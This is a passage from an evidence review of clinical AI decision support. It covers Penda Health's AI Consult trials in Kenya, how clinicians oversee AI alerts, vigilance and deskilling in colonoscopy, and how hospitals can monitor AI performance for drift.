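Vignette experiments can show whether clinicians make better decisions, but not whether patients become healthier. To find that out, researchers have to follow real patients after a visit and compare those whose clinician had the system with those whose clinician did not. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, found comparatively few prospective studies of this kind. Clinics in Kenya are an unusually well-documented case, because researchers have studied successive versions of the same tool there in an audit, a quality-improvement study and a randomised trial.

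### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Officers got feedback only if they clicked a button, and in many visits they didn't click it.

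A second version has run in the background since January 2025. When an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The officer then sees green if there are no concerns, a yellow bell that they may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. Officers therefore record their own judgement before they see the system's feedback.

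In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer, Vyonne Njeri, described seeing a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This case shows that the tool can help, but not how often.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians, and independent physicians looked for errors in the notes from clinicians with and without it. The table shows the results. The last column is an estimate, equal to the absolute reduction in errors divided by the relative reduction.

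| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided | Approximate share of visits with an error, without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

Penda also phoned patients after their visits. Of those whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

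The reductions in errors are large for a tool that leaves every decision to the clinician. But the physicians judged care from the notes alone, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting officers to write fuller notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and most of the others at Penda, so an independent test was desirable.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and each officer's patients formed a cluster. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

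The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. The patients, the assistants and these physicians did not know which group a patient was in.

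Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The odds ratio divides the odds with AI Consult by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. From the raw counts it would be:

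(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The raw result therefore slightly disfavours AI Consult, while the adjusted result favours it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw figures of 2.2% and 2.0%, whereas NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both said that the difference was not statistically significant, but someone who read only one account could be mistaken about its direction.

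### Why the two figures point in opposite directions

The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers. Some clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. Zimmerman, the clinic with the most patients in the trial, had 1,088 in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other group. Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whether or not the tool works.

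An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of the patients whose clinicians used it attended the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

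Randomisation should prevent such imbalances on average, but Agweyu and colleagues randomised the 103 officers rather than the 9,347 patients. With about six officers per clinic, chance could easily put most of a clinic's officers in the same group. They describe assigning officers in small blocks but do not mention balancing the groups within each clinic.

Differences between officers could have a similar effect. One busy officer with many failures adds a lot to a group's raw total, but the statistical model attributes those failures partly to that officer. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the figures diverge, so the relative importance of clinics and officers is unknown. They report that the estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 clinics are weaker support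 than 14 independent results would be.

The adjusted figure seems the better estimate because it accounts for a visible imbalance. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit and a large increase in failures are both unlikely. Researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other group. These losses are small for a trial of this size but not compared with the 196 failures, so they add a little uncertainty that the interval does not include.

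Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it were hospitalised or died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe AI Consult as safe, but they also say, more cautiously, that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

Physicians on the trial's expert panel also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) and a comprehensive account of the visit (1.68). All three differences were statistically significant and consistent with the earlier study's finding of fewer errors.

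Officers' care for patients with common conditions changed much less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% in the AI Consult group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed in the AI Consult group and 5.5% in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there were no clear differences in malaria prescribing or in the care of malnourished children. Officers with AI Consult classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this was because the tool had identified some patients as already diabetic.

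AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading text written by GPT-4o. However, some of the prescribing comparisons were small (only 315 patients had a fever), and the panel may have seen real improvements in conditions that the researchers did not track separately. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents, excluding the system's other costs.

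*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) relies less on notes. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans without knowing which had received help, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. Comparing two plans for the same patient keeps differences between clinics or health workers from distorting the results. But each patient can receive only one treatment, so the comparison cannot show whether the other plan would have led to a better recovery.

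### What officers did with the red alerts

The Kenyan trial also provides direct evidence about clinician oversight during real care. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged whether the advice was safe, whether the officer followed it and whether that decision was clinically justified. The table combines the counts from the published diagram of these decisions.

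| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **All advice** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
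| *Decisions judged justified* | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

About 92% of the advice was definitely or mostly safe. Officers rejected 23% of the advice, and the panel considered 72% of those rejections unjustified.

That last figure is easy to misread because Agweyu and colleagues do not give the criteria for "justified". They say only that the panel assessed whether the decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified. An earlier summary of the trial plan, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), does not define the term either. The counts give a clue to its meaning, since the panel accepted 92% of decisions to follow the advice fully, 15% of decisions to follow part of it and 8% of decisions to reject it. In most of the 716 unjustified decisions, officers did less than the system advised. They followed the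 advice fully in only 15.

The panel may have been too strict about partial agreement. The intensive care clinicians who "negotiated" with the AI Clinician showed that following part of a recommendation can be sensible. A Nairobi officer might have skipped a test because the patient could not pay for it, or because the child looked well, without writing down the reason. The panel also judged at least eight rejections unjustified even though it had not rated the rejected advice safe. Officers rejected 26 pieces of advice that the panel had rated neutral or unsafe, but it considered only 18 rejections of any kind justified.

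The safety ratings are more useful for judging oversight. Officers rejected 17 of the 42 pieces of somewhat or clearly unsafe advice, or 40%, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 27% to 56%). They also rejected 206 of the 918 pieces of safe or mostly safe advice, or 22%. Only 17 of the 223 rejections therefore stopped unsafe advice. The laboratory experiments led us to expect this pattern when errors are rare, and it also appeared in these real consultations. The officers were not very selective, and they rejected safe advice more often than they failed to reject unsafe advice.

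We cannot compare these rejections directly with the break-even formula in the previous section, because when an officer rejects advice from AI Consult, the original plan stands, and that plan may have been adequate. The review also did not include visits where the light stayed green when it should have turned red, so it does not cover problems that the system missed.

### The audit of the first version

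*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from an audit of the version that officers had to request. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. Officers followed 25 of the 115 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48.

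Officers rejected 42% of the harmful advice outright, close to the 40% for unsafe red-alert advice in the later trial. The two figures come from different versions of the tool and different ways of selecting cases, so the match may be partly chance. Still, in both cases officers seem to have let more than half of the harmful advice through, at least in part.

Some of the model's errors were easy for a local clinician to recognise. It read "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The most common harmful suggestions were inappropriate medications, which are probably harder to spot.

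The audit also found that the model's advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. The balance is favourable by number, but the counts do not reflect how serious each risk was. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. Officers made no changes in response to the model in 62% of visits, which limited both its benefits and its harms.

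Penda's staff had earlier checked 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in the 99 cases that staff could score would be about 0.03%, so the staff and the physicians probably applied different standards. If staff counted only major concerns, which occurred in 2.5% of responses in the later audit, the chance of finding none would be about 8%.

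### Why outcomes are hard to move

Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham account that even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly in primary care, because much of that care is for common conditions, some of which resolve by themselves.

The two Penda studies suggest that most treatment errors do not lead to a failure that anyone detects within two weeks. In the quality-improvement study, an estimated 55% of visits without AI Consult had a treatment error. In the trial, treatment failed for 2.0% of patients without it. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different periods and defined errors and failures differently, and researchers who rely on telephone calls may miss errors from which patients recover. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a mistake might have mattered most.

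Rare outcomes require very large trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an unrelated one. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the number by 1.5. The next table uses the same multiplier and gives the total for both groups, without allowing for patients lost to follow-up.

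| Fall in the rate of treatment failure | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | about 7,000 |
| 2% to 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 2% to 1.74% | about 128,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for the scenario in the first row and set a target of 9,000 patients. The 2.0% failure rate in the group without AI Consult was exactly what they had assumed, although they partly attribute the trial's limited precision to fewer failures than expected. The larger problem was their assumption that the tool could halve the number of failures.

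The last row is based on a 13% fall, matching the reduction in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found. That would be a fair prediction if every failure resulted from a treatment error and failures fell in proportion to errors. Some failures have other causes, such as patients who cannot afford their medicine, so the real effect would probably be smaller and the trial would have to be larger. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

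Researchers could measure an outcome closer to the clinician's decision, such as whether the prescription was right. This takes fewer patients, but it leaves open whether a better prescription made the patient healthier. Longer follow-up would help with some conditions. Treating high blood pressure mainly prevents strokes and heart disease years later, so a 14-day follow-up would miss that benefit even if AI Consult had helped officers find every case.

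### Are randomised trials the right test?

Before the Kenyan trial, Genin and Grote argued in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021) that randomised trials are necessary for medical AI but not sufficient. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but Genin and Grote are mainly concerned with what can go wrong afterwards, because an AI system affects patients only through clinicians, who differ from each other and react to being tested.

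Patients of more experienced clinicians may do better whether or not the clinician uses AI, which is called the physician effect. This effect matters most in trials with few clinicians, and several of the early trials that Genin and Grote reviewed had only four to eight. Junior clinicians tend to gain more from AI than senior ones, so an uneven mix of experience could also distort the result.

Clinicians in the group without AI might also work harder to compete with it. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who died trying to outperform a steam drill. Clinicians with AI might be unusually alert because the system is new, or use it badly because they have not yet learned its limits. A short trial would then measure how they work while adjusting to the system rather than in ordinary use.

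Hiding the AI from clinicians could reduce competition, but is hard to do well. In a trial of a system that points out bowel growths during colonoscopy, researchers gave the comparison group false alerts on bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that these alerts distract the doctors in that group, which makes the AI look better than it is. They suggest varying how much help the system gives, so that every clinician expects assistance.

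Genin and Grote's other main criticism is that researchers are tempted to measure diagnostic accuracy instead of health, although finding more small growths may lead to more procedures without making patients healthier. They also want researchers to use observation and interviews as well as statistics to find out how the system changed clinicians' decisions, because an average result doesn't show how it came about.

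Most of these points are arguments for better trials, and the Kenyan trial addresses several of them. It had 103 clinicians and measured what happened to patients, and neither patients nor outcome assessors knew the group assignments. The review of red alerts found that officers fully followed only a fifth of the safe advice, which helps explain how the system could improve notes without clearly improving outcomes. Officers at Penda had already been able to request AI assistance in 2024. This probably reduced novelty effects, although some officers in the comparison group may have learned from the earlier version.

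The trial did not use the randomisation method that Genin and Grote favour, which assigns each patient to a clinician and then decides by chance whether the clinician gets AI help with that patient. Clinicians then serve as their own comparison, which would have avoided most of the imbalance between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues rejected this method because officers could not realistically switch back and forth without carrying over what they had learned. The quality-improvement study supports this concern. The share of visits with AI Consult in which officers' first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers learned to avoid the errors. If they had applied the same lessons to patients without AI, the comparison would have understated the tool's effect. Randomising officers separately within each clinic might have been a good compromise, as it would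 have balanced the clinics without asking anyone to switch.

A stronger practical objection is that trials are slow and models change quickly. The trial used GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues say their results describe a particular version at a particular time. If the 16 clinics kept enrolling patients at the same rate, they would need more than three years to reach 139,000. By then Penda would probably have changed the model, perhaps several times, and the result would apply to a tool no longer in use.

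This is a good reason not to require a huge trial for every new version, but it doesn't justify relying on error counts alone. Korom and colleagues estimated from the quality-improvement study that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. Without the trial, people could easily have assumed that many patients recovered faster as a result. The trial also found that officers often leave good advice unused. That finding will probably still apply to models after GPT-4o, because a better model would not by itself change how people work with the tool. It seems reasonable to run a large trial when a tool is first introduced or its role changes substantially, and to check routine updates through smaller tests and monitoring.

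## Does the clinician's check hold up over time?

The experiments with planted errors were short, but a clinician may work with the same system for years. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases, and a new user corrects 70% of its errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. Together they make 43.5 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 50 for the system alone. If the user later corrects only 57% of the system's errors, the total is back at 50 and the check no longer reduces errors.

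There are three main reasons to expect clinicians' checks to become less effective over time. Clinicians may pay less attention when errors are rare. They may start dismissing alerts because they get so many. They may also lose skills they no longer practise because the system does the work.

### Attention when errors are rare

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying too heavily on human oversight to keep medical AI safe, because people's vigilance is unreliable. They suggest design strategies to make clinicians' vigilance more effective. The problem could grow as systems improve, according to a brief from the US health research agency AHRQ, because when a model rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes.

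The vigilance decrement is psychologists' term for a fall in detection during a long watch. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after about half an hour.

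Participants in a laboratory know that a miss will harm nobody, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied real breast screening in England, where 360 experts had read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women without AI. About 1% of the women had cancer, so a cancer was as rare as an error from a system that is right 99% of the time. The experts' sensitivity did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in part of the data they worked through the batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both, so easier cases at the end of a batch cannot explain the drop in recalls.

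A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists was slightly less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases in a session, the radiologists' cancer detections fell by about 5% and their false alarms by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women as a session went on, and that this reluctance leads them to miss more cancers at some decision thresholds than at others.

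If clinicians who check an AI system become more reluctant to object, they will wrongly override it less often but also correct fewer of its errors. In the example above, suppose that wrongful overrides fell from 3% to 2%. The check would then reduce the total number of errors as long as clinicians corrected more than 38% of the system's errors. However, more of the remaining errors would be ones the clinicians had let through, and the total would not show this change.

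I would not expect the English result to carry over fully to AI oversight. The mammogram readers searched for cancer themselves and chose their own breaks, whereas a clinician given an AI output can accept it without searching. Accepting an output is also less work than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid program that flags a nodule the clinician considers a benign cyst. To override the program, the clinician has to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. The screening data also cover only hours of work, so they are little evidence of how a clinician would check after seeing a year of correct outputs.

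### Too many alerts, or a tool left unopened

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts with less and less thought after receiving many unimportant ones. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive care staff, lists it among the reasons that such systems are poorly adopted. Alert fatigue could arise with the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues checked. At most 1 in 24 of its high scores was followed by sepsis within four hours, so a nurse who got used to dismissing them might also dismiss a correct one.

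A tool that clinicians open when they want it doesn't interrupt them, but they may stop opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83).

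If the ratio stayed the same throughout a shift, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the tool at the start would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but doctors further into a shift may also have more patients waiting, so the association with hours could reflect either or both. The fall over the four weeks may be partly due to novelty wearing off, or to doctors learning where the tool was useful. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98).

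The trial measured whether doctors opened the tool, not whether they caught its errors. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, so there were few errors to catch. Doctors who don't open the tool can't be misled by it, but a hospital that relies on it for a second opinion may not get one late in a shift. Penda Health addressed unopened advice by running AI Consult in the background, which again raises the question of how many alerts to show.

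### Colonoscopy without AI after AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

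Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised the concern. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

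When working without AI, the clinicians found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

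The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so something else may have changed. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas than women, so the difference in sex cannot explain the fall. Zhou is more concerned about unmeasured differences between the patients, how the researchers selected the later group, and withdrawal time, which the study did not report. Withdrawal time is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, and endoscopists find less in a shorter inspection.

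Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) covers the same study, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations with AI. That is lower than their rate without AI before the software was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. We would expect a lower rate if something unrelated to AI, such as a change in patients, had reduced detection in all examinations. The period after the introduction may also have been busier, with 1,382 examinations in three months compared with 795 in the three months before. If workload did rise, hurried endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas with or without the software.

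Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most endoscopists, which they took as a sign that behaviour had really changed. But each endoscopist averaged only 42 examinations without AI before its introduction and 34 after, too few to tell whose detection had changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later prospective study by Norwegian researchers, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory diagnosis. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

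| Study and endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The result for the inexperienced group is less certain, because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group was also gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

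The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear after AI use ends. The Polish conditions are closer to those in a hospital whose system fails for a day, and the Norwegian conditions to those in a hospital that stops using the system.

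Other studies suggest no loss of skill, but their evidence is weak. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group reports that Japanese endoscopists maintained their detection without AI. The group cautions that the study was observational and that the endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from skills learned with it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six endoscopists.

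van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the word "deskilling" itself. They describe a "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

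They also raise the possibility that trials may overstate the benefit of the software itself. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. The eight-point gap would overstate the benefit if the endoscopists working without AI had already lost skill through using it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking, in each trial, whether the comparison group had used AI before.

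These studies measured oversight only indirectly, because they counted what endoscopists found alone, not how often they noticed a growth that the software had missed. Endoscopists who find less alone would probably also notice fewer of the software's misses. A plausible mechanism is that they wait for a marker to appear, which would make them least likely to look where the software has marked nothing. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which both Zhou and Pedersen and colleagues cite, people's eyes travelled less far across the image when the software was on.

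### Possible remedies

Asking clinicians to judge each case before they see the AI's output should help preserve their skills, because they practise on every case. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori mention similar "cognitive-forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept an answer. The best evidence from long-term use is indirect. At Penda, where officers enter their own diagnosis first, Korom and colleagues saw signs of learning rather than lost skill, but they did not compare this order with showing the advice first. Judging first is also hard in colonoscopy, where the software marks growths while the endoscopist is still looking.

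The case for fewer alerts depends on how staff respond to them. In the earlier example, 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease, and the system raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. If tired staff act on half of the alerts, they will find nine of the 20 patients. Suppose a stricter cut-off gives 15 correct alerts and 29 false ones. The system now misses five patients instead of two, but staff will find more than nine if they act on over 60% of the alerts. At 80%, they would find 12. To choose the better cut-off, a hospital therefore needs to know how its staff's response changes as well as how accurate the system is.

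Known-error drills come from airport security, where operators routinely add images of simulated weapons to the X-rays that screeners see. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study that used such images to compare screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they chose. Both groups detected the same share of the simulated weapons. The study used the drill to measure detection, so it is not evidence that drills keep people alert.

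A hospital could do the same by planting wrong AI outputs among real ones, as long as the program revealed each one before anyone acted on it. These drills might also improve attention by making errors less rare, but for medical AI this is only a proposal. Measuring how well a clinician catches errors this way takes many cases. If a clinician caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true detection rate would run from about 39% to 78%, too wide to show a decline from 70% to 57%.

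The most direct remedy doctors propose for loss of skill is practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence, but it is based on expert consensus.

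Switching the software off from time to time may not be enough to preserve endoscopists' skill. In the Polish study, endoscopists still did 47% of their recorded examinations without AI after it was introduced, and detection fell in those examinations. If the loss of skill was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may need to include feedback on what the endoscopist missed, which a routine examination without AI does not provide. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning endoscopists who use AI to regular practice with feedback or to no such practice, then comparing their unaided detection a year later.

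## What can a hospital detect that one clinician cannot?

Even a clinician who never loses skill or attention sees too few serious errors to notice when they become more common. Suppose a clinician sees 2,000 outputs a year from a system that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. The clinician can expect two serious errors a year, or four if the error rate doubles. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of rare, independent events. With two expected, the chance of three or fewer is:

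e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.857

The clinician would see four or more errors in about 14% of years even if the system had not changed. If the error rate had doubled, the clinician would still see three or fewer in about 43% of years.

A hospital with 100 such clinicians can expect 200 serious errors a year at the old rate and 400 at the new one. Chance alone would rarely move a count of 200 by more than about 30, so the increase would be clear. It would probably show within a month or two, because the expected monthly count would rise from 17 to 33.

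This only works if clinicians recognise the errors and record them. Suppose 200 serious errors occur each year and clinicians record half of them. If the error rate then doubles, but clinicians have become less attentive and record only a quarter, the hospital still counts 100 a year.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a standing hospital group to review AI failures, independent of the people who develop or sell the system. Each review would produce a short case summary, a classification of the failure, a corrective action, an accountable owner and a follow-up plan. These reviews could explain individual failures and encourage staff to report them, but they could not measure how often the system fails because the group would see only the errors somebody noticed.

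### Tracking inputs and outputs

Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters a system's performance. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how staff code diagnoses among the causes. The COVID-19 pandemic changed several of these at once, and models developed before it performed unpredictably.

A hospital can look for drift without knowing any patient's diagnosis. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review by Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), calls this indirect monitoring. The hospital records the normal pattern of the system's inputs, such as the average of each blood test and how often each is missing, then compares each new week or month with that baseline. If a new laboratory analyser gives slightly higher values for a test that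 a risk score uses, the change appears within days. The hospital can track the outputs the same way. A system that normally flags 116 of every 1,000 patients and suddenly flags 180 needs investigation.

Changes in the data do not reliably indicate changes in accuracy. A flu season can alter many inputs without making a system less accurate. Conversely, if a new vaccine makes a disease rarer among people with a certain cough, the inputs may look the same as before, but the system will overestimate the risk. Andersen and colleagues note that it can therefore be hard to tell whether a change calls for action.

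### Comparing outputs with later diagnoses

Direct monitoring measures the AI's performance. The hospital stores every output, links it to the patient's eventual diagnosis, and regularly recalculates measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value. In the review by Andersen and colleagues, 27 of the 39 sources described such accuracy measures.

The positive predictive value is a poor measure of drift when the disease becomes more or less common. In the earlier example of a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the predictive value rises from 16% to 27% if the prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, rises from 2% to 4%, although the system has not changed. One source in the review recommends dividing the predictive value by the prevalence, a measure called lift. Here lift falls from 7.8 to 6.8, so it is steadier than the predictive value but not constant.

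Results also vary by chance from month to month. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic system with an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, helps separate such variation from a real change.

Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs a month against the final diagnosis, and the system's usual error rate is 5%. They can expect 20 errors a month, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The chart's upper limit is conventionally three standard deviations above the average, or 33 errors. The hospital investigates if a month has 34 or more. At the usual error rate, this would happen by chance only about once in 40 years.

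Keeping false alarms this rare makes detection slow. If the error rate rises to 7%, the chance of crossing the limit in any month is about 14%, so the hospital would wait seven months on average. If reviewers check only 50 outputs a month, the average wait is nearly four years. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes most monitoring of radiology AI as laborious retrospective review of a small amount of labelled data, and such delays are most likely when so little data is reviewed.

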